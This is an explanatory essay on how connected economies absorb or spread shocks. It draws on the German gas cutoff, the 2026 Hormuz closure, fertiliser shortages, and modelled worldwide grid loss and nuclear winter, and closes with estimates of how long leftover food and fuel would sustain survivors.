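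They identify three trends that seem to be making the world more vulnerable: closer global connections, less diversity, and greater reliance on technology that no single person fully understands. Airlines carried 2 billion passengers in 2000 and 4 billion in 2019. Food production increasingly relies on a few staple grains, grown in a few countries and handled by a few companies.

But connections also make people safer, and Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment to explain how both can be true. If someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall, each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall.

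Sharing food through trade can prevent starvation when a few harvests fail, but spread it when many do. Suppose 100 regions each need at least 70% of a normal harvest to survive. In a bad year, 10 lose all their crops and the rest have normal harvests. Without trade, those 10 starve. If all 100 share their food equally, each gets 90% of a normal harvest and nobody starves. In a much worse year, 40 regions lose all their crops. Without trade, the other 60 still survive, but with equal sharing each region gets only 60% and all 100 starve.

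Real governments would probably stop exporting food before they let their own people starve. That would protect exporting countries from shortages elsewhere, at the expense of countries that import food. Export restrictions can also cause harm when there is enough food for everyone, because restricting trade after food prices jump usually pushes prices up further.

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a way to organise the problem but don't estimate its size, and they say their approach isn't a complete causal model. The size of shock that the links can absorb has to be established from evidence, and recent experience suggests it is larger than many people feared.

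### Germany without Russian gas

A formula in which every part is essential describes an engine better than an economy, because when an input becomes scarce, its price rises and people find another supplier, switch to a substitute, or give up its least valuable uses.

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was a test of how failures spread through supply chains. Germany had been buying 55% of its gas from Russia, which cut deliveries sharply from June and stopped them at the end of August. The head of the chemicals company BASF had warned that losing the gas could destroy the whole economy, because so many industries depended on chemicals. Studies funded by unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6–12%. A group of economists predicted a fall of 1–3%, and the German chancellor said on television that using mathematical models in this way was irresponsible.

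Three of those economists, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), later reported in *The Power of Substitution* that German output grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. The predictions compared output with and without the gas, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But a 12% loss would mean that the economy would have grown by about 12% with the gas, which is absurd.

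Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from elsewhere, including liquefied gas from the United States that arrived through Dutch terminals. It also used about 20% less gas than usual between July 2022 and March 2023. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Production fell by up to 20% in sectors such as chemicals and glass, but the fall did not spread through the supply chain. Manufacturers who needed those products could often import them, and total industrial output barely dropped.

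The mathematics behind this turns on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with others. When σ is zero, production follows a fixed recipe, so losing 20% of the gas means losing 20% of output. Moll and colleagues calculate that with σ at only 0.05, the same cut costs 2.7%. If gas makes up about 1% of all inputs by value, a standard formula reproduces their figure:

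output = (0.01 × g⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19)

Here g is the share of the gas that remains, and the exponent −19 is (σ − 1) ÷ σ. The same calculation for other cuts shows how quickly the protection fades.

| Gas lost | Output lost with a fixed recipe | Output lost if σ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% |
| 55% | 55% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |

The lower rows are far too crude to be forecasts, partly because people find more substitutes as time passes. Still, Germany lost 55% of its gas supply but had to cut its use by only 20% because other countries had gas to sell. Without those sellers, the pessimists' predictions might have been much more accurate.

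Government policy mattered too. According to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), Germany gave households and firms lump sums based on their past gas use instead of capping the price, so they still saved money by burning less. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the economists were right, but stresses that their method assumes prices still guide people's decisions and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy. Total output also doesn't capture all of the harm, since German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since 1950.

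### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war that damaged water plants around the Gulf in 2026 also disrupted trade on a much larger scale. The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Gulf. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil passed through it each day, roughly a fifth of what the world uses. From March to May the average was 2.7 million, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The agency calls this the largest supply disruption in history. In early April the price of crude oil reached a record 144 dollars a barrel, more than double its pre-war level.

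But people did not have to cut their oil use by anywhere near a fifth. The commentary and the May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) together show roughly how the world made up for the missing 17.3 million barrels a day.

| What made up the difference | Million barrels a day |
| --- | --- |
| Gulf oil that reached buyers by other routes | 2.9 |
| Extra production elsewhere | 1.6 |
| Lower consumption | 5.0 |
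| Oil drawn from storage | 3.8 |
| Surplus that would otherwise have gone into storage | 3.7 |

The rows add up to 17.0 because the figures cover slightly different periods. New routes and new production replaced only about a quarter of the lost supply. Stored oil and a lucky surplus covered more than two-fifths, and consumers went without the rest.

Even so, the rerouting was impressive. Saudi Arabia sent more crude through a pipeline across the country to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, where exports rose from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The Emirates used a pipeline to Fujairah, outside the strait, and sent some tankers along the Omani coast with their transponders off. American oil exports reached a record. Europe had bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East, so refiners in Europe, the United States and Nigeria made more of it. The IEA reported that extra shipments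 of liquefied natural gas, mainly from the United States and Canada, replaced around 70% of the gas that could no longer leave the Gulf.

Stored oil could not have filled the gap indefinitely. Much of it has to stay in pipes and tanks to keep them working, and some belongs to governments that may not want to share it. If all of it could be used, the 8.2 billion barrels the world had in stock before the war would last almost six years at 3.8 million barrels a day. By June the emergency reserves of the mostly rich OECD countries were at their lowest since December 1990, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Claims Control of Hormuz as Ship Attacks Hit New High*.

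The interim peace deal in June briefly raised hopes of relief, but fighting resumed in July, when 8.3 million barrels a day of Gulf production were still shut in, according to the August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). In September, *Oil flows through Strait of Hormuz rise on Saudi pivot* (Gnana, 2026) reported that Houthi attacks and threats had sharply reduced oil shipments through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, the main alternative route. Saudi Arabia moved some exports back to Hormuz. The Red Sea had worked as a backup for months, but the same conflict threatened both routes.

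### Fertiliser and food

The strait also normally carries about a third of the fertiliser shipped by sea, according to Food Security Portal's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*. Gulf factories use natural gas to make ammonia and then urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser. The region's refineries and gas plants also produce sulphur as a by-product. Chemical companies elsewhere turn the sulphur into sulphuric acid, which they need to make phosphate fertiliser from rock. A shipping problem in the Gulf can therefore hold up a phosphate factory thousands of kilometres away, even if its supply of rock is normal.

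The OPEC Fund reported that the price of urea had roughly doubled by the end of April, while that of a common phosphate fertiliser had risen by about 35%. China, Russia, Turkey and Egypt limited exports to protect their farmers. By June, world trade in fertiliser was down by 30%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Global Fertiliser Trade Drops 30% Amid Mideast War* (2026). The export limits amplified the shortage, leaving importers with even less fertiliser although the war had not damaged those four countries' factories.

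In September, nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels while a sulphur shortage kept phosphate scarce and expensive, according to *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) by IFPRI, a food policy research institute. Nitrogen's recovery did not come from the Gulf, because the Middle East's fertiliser exports were still down 70% at the end of October, according to Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026).

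A fertiliser shortage takes time to reduce harvests. The world did not run short of grain in 2026. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reports that the UN's food agency expected that year's cereal harvest to be the second largest on record. Farmers had probably bought much of their fertiliser for the 2026 crop before prices rose, and soil keeps some phosphate from earlier years. The same article reports warnings of smaller supplies in 2027, when a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, might also hurt crops.

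The Gulf states themselves import most of their food, and much of it normally comes through the strait. The Emirates, Oman and Saudi Arabia have ports outside it, from which lorries can carry food inland. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have none, so they depend largely on roads across Saudi Arabia when ships can't get through.

### How things stood late in 2026

By autumn, crude oil was recovering much faster than ordinary shipping. Gulf crude exports reached 15 million barrels a day in October, about 82% of their pre-war level (Schuler, 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). The price of crude had fallen to around 93 dollars a barrel, from a peak of 136 that month. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reported that world oil supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, and that stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October.

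Products that need more processing recovered more slowly. Exports of refined fuels and of liquefied petroleum gas, which many households in Asia cook with, were still about half their pre-war level. Diesel in Europe cost 77% more than before the war. Lorries need refined fuel, so surplus crude does little to help where refineries are the bottleneck. Governments planned to release another 71 million barrels from emergency stocks by the end of February, including 15 million of diesel.

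The strait was still dangerous. In mid-November about 65% fewer ships than normal were passing through, and Schuler reports seven attacks on tankers in one week. In early December, crossings by ships with their transponders on were down to 6% of normal, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Total traffic was higher, because many ships now cross with their transponders off.

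Nine months of disruption had made fuel and fertiliser expensive and caused shortages, especially in Asia, but had not come close to causing civilisation to collapse. This is evidence against the view that the modern economy is so tightly connected that losing one major trade route would make it collapse.

### When no supplier escapes

Both Germany and the oil importers of 2026 relied on suppliers that the shock had spared. This gets harder as the shock grows. If a tenth of the world's suppliers stop, the others can fill the gap by producing 11% more. If half stop, the rest have to double their output, and if nine-tenths stop, the remaining tenth have to produce ten times as much. Most factories can produce 11% more, but hardly any can produce ten times as much without new buildings and machines, which they would have to order from other factories.

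Stocks would also shrink much faster. If all oil production stopped and people kept using about 100 million barrels a day, the 8.2 billion barrels in storage before the Hormuz crisis would last less than three months, even if every barrel were usable. Rationing could keep ambulances and tractors running for years, just as it could make the Gulf's water last longer, but somebody would have to collect the fuel and decide who got it.

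Substitution also depends on working systems. German firms needed ships, terminals, banks, telephones and trusted prices to replace Russian gas. An event that stopped payments and communications would make it harder to find a spare part even where one existed. Governments might also hoard supplies, as several did with fertiliser in 2026 when the shortage was still fairly mild.

The COVID-19 pandemic is perhaps the closest recent example of a shock that reached almost every country at once. Many governments restricted exports of masks and medical equipment, and a shortage of chips held up car production around the world. Yet supplies of food, water and power continued nearly everywhere, which shows that a worldwide shock need not stop essential services. But the virus damaged no power stations, ports or factories, and most of the people who ran them could keep working.

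## What a worldwide loss of electricity and industry would do

In a *global infrastructure loss*, electricity and industry would fail across most of the world at once, so no untouched region could send fuel, food or spare parts to the rest. This has never happened. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists four events that might cause it: an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a very deadly pandemic, and a coordinated cyber-attack on many countries' grids.

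### What could stop the grids

A solar storm begins when the Sun ejects a cloud of charged particles. If the cloud hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives slowly varying electric currents along power lines and into large transformers. The transformers heat up and lower the grid's voltage. If the voltage collapses quickly, safety switches cut the power and most of the equipment survives, but if the voltage holds, some transformers may burn out.

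In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours. It also wrecked a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey.

The usual benchmark for an extreme geomagnetic storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs around the world. Pete Riley (2012), in *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, estimated the chance of another at about 12% per decade. David Moriña and colleagues (2019), in *Probability Estimation of a Carrington-like Geomagnetic Storm*, estimated it at 0.5–1.9% per decade. One such storm in about 170 years implies a chance of about 6% per decade, so a few per cent is a reasonable guess.

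Engineers disagree about how long the blackout would last. John Kappenman estimated in *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (2010) that an extreme storm could put more than 300 of America's largest transformers at risk. NERC, the grid reliability body, concluded in *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) that the most likely worst-case outcome was a voltage collapse, which would black out a large area but do little permanent damage. Large transformers are often custom-made, and Moersdorf and colleagues report that production takes 12–24 months, in factories that need electricity.

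The currents are usually strongest at high latitudes, so Canada and Scandinavia would be in more danger than India or Brazil. Operators would probably have at least half a day's warning, in which they could disconnect vulnerable equipment.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere may kill nobody directly, but it creates an *electromagnetic pulse*. The first part of the pulse can destroy electronics, and a slower part affects transformers much as a solar storm does. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. One explosion could affect the whole contiguous United States, but it would take several to black out most of the world. The damage would mostly fall on the countries at war and their neighbours.

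According to *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war this century above 10%. The chance of a nuclear war that produces a large electromagnetic pulse is lower, because the war might involve no high-altitude explosions. The damage a pulse would do is disputed, and nobody has tested one on a modern grid. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in 2008 that a pulse could disable American infrastructure for a long time. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, found in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (2019) that one explosion could black out several states but would probably ruin few large transformers.

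A pandemic would not damage the equipment but might keep its operators at home. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which specialists gave a 3% chance that an engineered disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and forecasters with strong track records gave 0.8%. Either group might still expect the grids to keep running during such a pandemic.

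A pandemic could reach every country more easily than the other causes could. The main uncertainty is how workers would behave. In spring 2020 the operator of New York's grid had control-room staff live at work for weeks. Moersdorf and colleagues think a disease would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19 to cut off the power supply. Some workers would probably still turn up if they had protective equipment and their families were safe, but a grid needs line crews, fuel deliveries and replacement parts as well as control-room staff.

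The chance of a worldwide loss must be lower than any of these figures, since most solar storms, wars and pandemics would leave many grids working. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure, a chance of over 90% that at least one large shock will hit world harvests this century. But most of that chance comes from several major farming regions having bad harvests at the same time, which would not cut off electricity.

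### The first days and weeks

Arizona State University's *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (2026) describes how food is transported from farms to processors and then to shops and restaurants. A blackout would interrupt every stage. Chilled and frozen food is the most vulnerable, according to The Food Institute's *Blackouts in the Forecast for Summer*. Without power, a closed household fridge keeps food safe for about four hours, and a full freezer for about two days.

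Farms would lose food too. Dairy farmers could not run their milking machines or chill the milk, and in hot weather a shed full of chickens can overheat within hours once the fans stop. Grain in silos would keep much longer, but most mills could not grind it. Shops would have tins and dry goods for a few days, but they could not take card payments, and they would get fewer and fewer deliveries as lorry drivers struggled to refuel.

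Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled how these failures build up. They linked the power grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce in one simulation, and checked it against Venezuela's blackouts of 2019. Then they tried two larger shocks to the United States:

| Shock | Recovery of the grid | Result for food |
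| --- | --- | --- |
| Large cyber-attack | Weeks or months | Consumption drops substantially, but there are probably enough calories for everyone if people share them fairly |
| Electromagnetic pulse over most of the contiguous states | A year | Possible famine |

The Venezuelan test supports the model's predictions for the first week or two better than those for a whole year, because the worst of the blackouts lasted about a week in most places and the country could still import food and fuel. In a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, Americans could not count on relief from abroad.

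### When the farm supplies run out

On farms, irrigation would fail first because electric pumps would stop, though gravity-fed canals would keep running. About a fifth of the world's cultivated land is irrigated, and it produces 40% of the food.

Fuel would last longer if governments kept it for farming. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world has about 319 million tonnes of petrol and diesel in storage, measured by energy content. People normally burn that much oil in less than a month. Farms use only 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the diesel alone, 147 million tonnes, could run the world's farm machinery for about 16 months. Moersdorf and colleagues would leave the petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries and cargo ships cannot burn it, and any diesel used to carry grain to cities would leave less for tractors.

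Fertiliser would be scarcer. Factories make about 12% more nitrogen fertiliser each year than farmers use, and Moersdorf and colleagues treat this surplus as the first year's stock. They found no equivalent figure for pesticides, so they assumed a similar share.

Manure could not replace the lost fertiliser. People would probably slaughter most livestock to save grain, keeping cattle mainly for ploughing. If one animal works five hectares and produces 40 kg of nitrogen a year, each hectare gets 8 kg, roughly a tenth of what an average hectare of cropland now gets from fertiliser.

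### How much the harvests would shrink

To estimate the loss of yield, Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across at the equator. For maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat, they compared each cell's yield with its climate, soil, irrigation, nitrogen, pesticides and use of machinery. They used 80% of the cells to fit this formula and the other 20% to test it:

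ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures its effect. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation and losing nitrogen each cut the yield by 30%, losing both leaves 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the original yield.

They then changed the inputs to match two phases. In the first year, tractors still run and farmers share out the remaining fertiliser and pesticides, but powered irrigation has stopped. From the second year, all these stocks are gone, and people and animals do the work.

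| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss from the second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. But growing them depends heavily on machinery, so yields drop sharply when the fuel runs out.

The most intensively farmed places lose the most. Average yield losses in North America and Oceania rise from about 30% in the first phase to almost 48% in the second, and parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% in both phases, but Africans would not necessarily be safest, because many African farmers already have low yields and little to spare.

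The true losses would probably be larger than modelled. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable worldwide data on seeds or crop varieties, so their model leaves them out. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed that they buy each year, and seed saved from hybrids may do badly. The model also overestimates the lowest yields, and it implies that rice farmers would harvest over 10% more without pesticides, which is hard to believe. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a 60% loss.

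The first harvests after a collapse might be worse than those of present-day farms without machines. Farmers who work without tractors today usually own hand tools or an ox and know how to use them, while someone who loses a tractor halfway through a season has neither the equipment nor the skill.

Farmers could also adapt in ways the model omits, such as planting different crops. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that non-industrial methods, including emergency foods, could feed everyone several times over. Even if that is physically possible, millions of people would have to learn the methods and organise themselves before their food ran out.

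### Why the average does not show who eats

Moersdorf and colleagues assume that enough transport survives to take supplies to farms and food to people. Their figures therefore describe how much food would grow, and far fewer people might eat than those harvests could feed.

Suppose a country has 100 people who each need 2,100 kilocalories a day. Thirty live in farming areas and have 5,000 kilocalories each, and 70 live in cities and have 1,000 each.

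average = (30 × 5,000 + 70 × 1,000) ÷ 100 = 2,200 kilocalories

The 70 city dwellers are starving even though the average food supply is enough for everyone. The farming areas have a daily surplus of 87,000 kilocalories and the cities are short of 77,000, so feeding everyone means moving almost nine-tenths of the surplus every day. If lorries can move only half the surplus and the cities share it equally, each city dweller gets about 1,620 kilocalories a day and all 70 still go hungry. If the authorities instead give full rations to as many people as possible, 39 get enough and 31 stay on 1,000 kilocalories.

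Cost, as well as transport, can keep people from getting food. In 2020 the world produced more than enough food for everyone, but 720–811 million people were undernourished, many because they could not afford it.

Stored food would buy time where people could reach it. World food reserves usually cover 4–7 months of normal use. If harvests fell by 40%, the stores would only have to make up the missing 40%, and the endurance formula gives:

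4 to 7 months ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 10 to 17.5 months

People could stretch this further by eating the maize and soybeans that now go to livestock. But the calculation treats the world's food as a single shared supply, and a city with two weeks of food would run out in two weeks if deliveries stopped.

### Cooling after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could damage harvests even in countries whose grids survived. Burning cities produce black soot, and a very intense fire may carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot and makes it rise further. It can stay aloft for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two or three years after the war.

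In 2022, climate, crop and fisheries researchers estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They simulated six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. The smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents a war between the United States, its allies and Russia.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Fall in crop calories | People killed by the explosions | People without food after two years |
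| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Average temperatures over cropland fall by as much as 1.5 °C with the least soot and 14.8 °C with the most. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C colder than now in the last ice age. Ozone damage would do further harm by letting in more ultraviolet light. ScienceAlert's *A nuclear winter could destroy much of the world's food supply* reports a simulation in which maize production fell by 87%, including 7 percentage points from ultraviolet light, and took 7 to 12 years to recover.

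For the last column of the table, the researchers assumed that all international food trade stops and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. The column is not a forecast of deaths. Its total is out of a world population of 6.7 billion.

The same researchers found that with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Most of the 2.5 billion in that row would starve because food was not shared between countries, was fed to animals or was thrown away. With 150 million tonnes, there would be far too little food however people shared it, though Australia might still grow enough wheat for its own population.

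### The dispute over soot

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much would get there, which depends on several uncertain quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne burned × share reaching the stratosphere

If each of the five factors were half as large as a modeller assumed, the result would be 32 times smaller. The worst case would fall from 150 million tonnes to 4.7 million, slightly less than in the mildest case.

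*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, finds large uncertainties at every step. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War. Blast waves can put fires out or leave smouldering rubble, and nobody knows how much of the rising soot rain would remove. The expert committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how cold the world would get.

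It did propose more realistic scenarios for future studies. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in the worst case above. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, that would produce about 68 million tonnes. This would still be more than in the 2.5 billion row, so using fewer weapons would not by itself remove the danger.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, offered a more direct challenge in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They simulated the fire from a single weapon in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. University researchers replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel to produce a firestorm. This objection is serious because dense city centres have much more to burn than suburbs.

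Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have tended to play it down. He suspects the laboratories of protecting their institutional interests and notes that they accuse their critics of political motives, but neither accusation is evidence about how high soot rises.

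Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 rose into the stratosphere as the Sun warmed it, and stayed there for months. This supports the idea that sunlight can heat soot enough to make it rise, but those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the mildest nuclear scenario. They also don't show how much soot a burning city would send up.

Severe cooling after a large nuclear war is plausible enough to plan for, but the famine figures depend on the amount of soot assumed. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

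### How food trade would change

Nearly all the famine estimates above assume that food trade stops completely. Jehn and colleagues studied what would happen if trade continued but harvests shrank. They mapped the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans between countries, then cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields would fall.

| Catastrophe | Typical loss of food imports |
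| --- | --- |
| Loss of infrastructure, after stocks run out | 25–50% |
| 37 million tonnes of soot | 50–100% |
| Both together | 70–100% for many countries |

The median loss of wheat yield is similar in the first two cases, but the soot does more damage to trade because the cold it brings hits the northern exporters hardest. Losing fertiliser and fuel lowers yields almost everywhere. Under the soot, wheat yields fall so far in Canada, the United States and Russia that Australia becomes the only major exporter left. If Australia kept its wheat at home, international trade in wheat would practically end.

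These figures are a minimum, because Jehn and colleagues left out export bans. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 40% to 60 tonnes, in the model it exports 18 tonnes and keeps 42. A real government might ban exports, because even the whole harvest would be less than the 70 tonnes its people normally eat.

The model also leaves out transport by ship and lorry. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that losing transport could make an infrastructure loss worse than a loss of sunlight, which would reverse the order in their results. That seems likely if the blackout lasts, because a country with a good harvest but no working ports could not ship food overseas.

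### When the climate and the supply chains fail together

A large nuclear war could cause both problems at once, since it would destroy factories, perhaps disable grids, and cool the planet. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II*, a review from the 1980s, examined the cold and the loss of farm supplies separately. It suggested that together they might leave little or no farm production across as much as a hemisphere.

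The losses overlap, so the total is smaller than their sum. If cold halves a harvest and the lack of inputs cuts what remains by 45%, farmers keep 0.5 × 0.55, or 27.5% of the original. They lose 72.5%, rather than the 95% you would get by adding the two losses.

People would also need more protection from the weather. Jehn and colleagues cite a fall of up to 8 °C in average air temperature over land with 37 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. If a family keeps its house at 20 °C and the temperature outside falls from 5 °C to −3 °C, the difference between inside and outside grows from 15 to 23 degrees, and the stove needs about 50% more fuel. A woodpile that would have lasted 150 days would last 98. The family would also need more food to chop the extra wood, while less food is growing.

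Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, modelled the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, no industry and no fertiliser. In their model, farmers plough with draught animals and plant winter wheat, which tolerates cold. They work more than 700 million hectares of existing cropland and clear another 120 million, mostly in the tropics. Over seven years they harvest 8.3 billion tonnes, but the working animals eat a quarter of it. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that, because trade would also collapse, the harvest could meet only 30% of the world's calorie needs.

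A summary of the same work gives a more hopeful figure, enough food for over half the world's people by the fourth year. The two figures may be compatible. The wheat left after feeding the animals would provide roughly 1,000 kilocalories a day for each of eight billion people, about half of what they need. Without trade, some of it would go to waste in countries with too much while people elsewhere starved.

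### What would fail first

The table shows roughly how long different buffers would last if the power went off worldwide and stayed off, and nobody managed a large repair. Individual places could do much better or worse.

| Time to failure | Buffers |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes to days | Air conditioning, heat pumps and most gas boilers; desalination plants; refrigerators; mobile phones and card payments; piped water in cities that depend on pumps |
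| Weeks to months | Stored water in Gulf cities; hospital generators; urban food supplies; food aboard submarines and polar stations; most road transport |
| About one to two years | Carefully rationed diesel for farms; fertiliser and pesticide stocks; grain reserves, if harvests fell by 40% and people could share them |
| Several years or longer | Clothing and bedding; insulated houses; wood stoves; hand tools; some solar panels |

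Cooling from a nuclear war would move several of these effects to an earlier row of the table. If harvests fell by 90%, for example, grain reserves would last about four to eight months instead of 10 to 17.

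## Leftover supplies and the chance that some people survive

A catastrophe that kills most people leaves many of their belongings behind. Survivors could eat the food in warehouses, wear coats from abandoned shops and drive cars until the petrol went stale. Rodriguez calls the time when people can live on leftover goods the *grace period*, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. This period is one of her main reasons for thinking that humanity would survive the loss of its power grids and factories.

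### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez asks whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She assumes the initial deaths and physical damage have happened, and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Her view of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
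| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Large nuclear war | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

A comment under Rodriguez's post gives her estimate of the chance of extinction in the second case as 1–10%. She writes that the third case raises her estimate by 10–20% over the second. If she means percentage points, "fairly unlikely" in the third case means 11–30%. One sentence in the post calls extinction "fairly likely" in the third case, but this contradicts her other statements and is probably a slip. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or climate.

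In the first case she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, since four billion people could probably keep critical systems going in some regions. If it did, she expects survivors to fight over the remaining supplies until only 10–100 million people are left. One commenter strongly disagrees. Half as many people need half as much food, the next harvest would already be in the ground, and the survivors could farm only the better half of the land. The Black Death did not reduce the food supply per survivor. Another commenter replies that workers would probably stay at home while the disease was spreading, which could make industry collapse. Both could be right, because people might keep farming while power stations were unstaffed, but neither outcome comes near extinction.

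Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and the times she lists for each question add up to roughly 13–23 hours. Her sources include academic papers and interviews with experts, but also popular books, Wikipedia and, for one question, "random unvetted websites". She warns that her estimates of leftover supplies rest on particularly poor sources and dubious assumptions. Her conclusions are most convincing where simple arithmetic supports them.

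### How long the leftovers would last

The grace period follows the endurance formula with local resupply set to zero:

grace period = supplies left ÷ (survivors × daily use per person)

If nine-tenths of people die and the warehouses are undamaged, the food lasts ten times as long. Rodriguez assumes that people eat 2,100 kilocalories a day, the standard ration for refugees. She also assumes that the stock of bottled water equals 30 days of normal use, at a million bottles a minute, and that a person can survive on one bottle a day. She assumes that a war would destroy 55% of all supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance.

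The table below simplifies her calculation. It starts from seven months of food for everyone alive today, the top of the usual range for world reserves.

| Survivors | Supplies left | Food would last | Bottled water would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | All | 14 months | 11 days |
| 800 million | 45% | About 2½ years | 24 days |
| 800,000 | 45% | Centuries, if it never spoiled | 67 years |

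Most survivors could find a river or collect rain, so bottled water would matter mainly in dry places like Kuwait. With 800,000 survivors, supplies would spoil before people used them up. Rodriguez thinks the supplies would keep such a small population alive for well over a decade. She estimates that petrol would stay usable for about five years and diesel for ten, while a commenter says petrol would last only three to six months. The commenter's figure is closer to the usual advice for petrol in a can, though fuel in a sealed underground tank should keep longer.

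Her estimates for large populations conflict. In the post, she estimates that leftover goods would support billions of people for several months to a year. But in the 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she says that if half of all people died, the food and water would last less than a week. The post's estimate is more believable. Bottled water would run out in about four days at three bottles a day, which may explain the shorter figure, but grain would last far longer. *how much food is there* cites an estimate that the world has about eight months of food, which would last half the population 16 months.

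That estimate also varies by region, from about 4 months of food in Africa to about 32 months in Oceania, and survivors without ships could not move food between them. Stocks also vary by season and are lowest just before the Northern Hemisphere's harvest. A commenter on Rodriguez's post thinks a catastrophe at that time would leave about half as much food as one at the end of the year.

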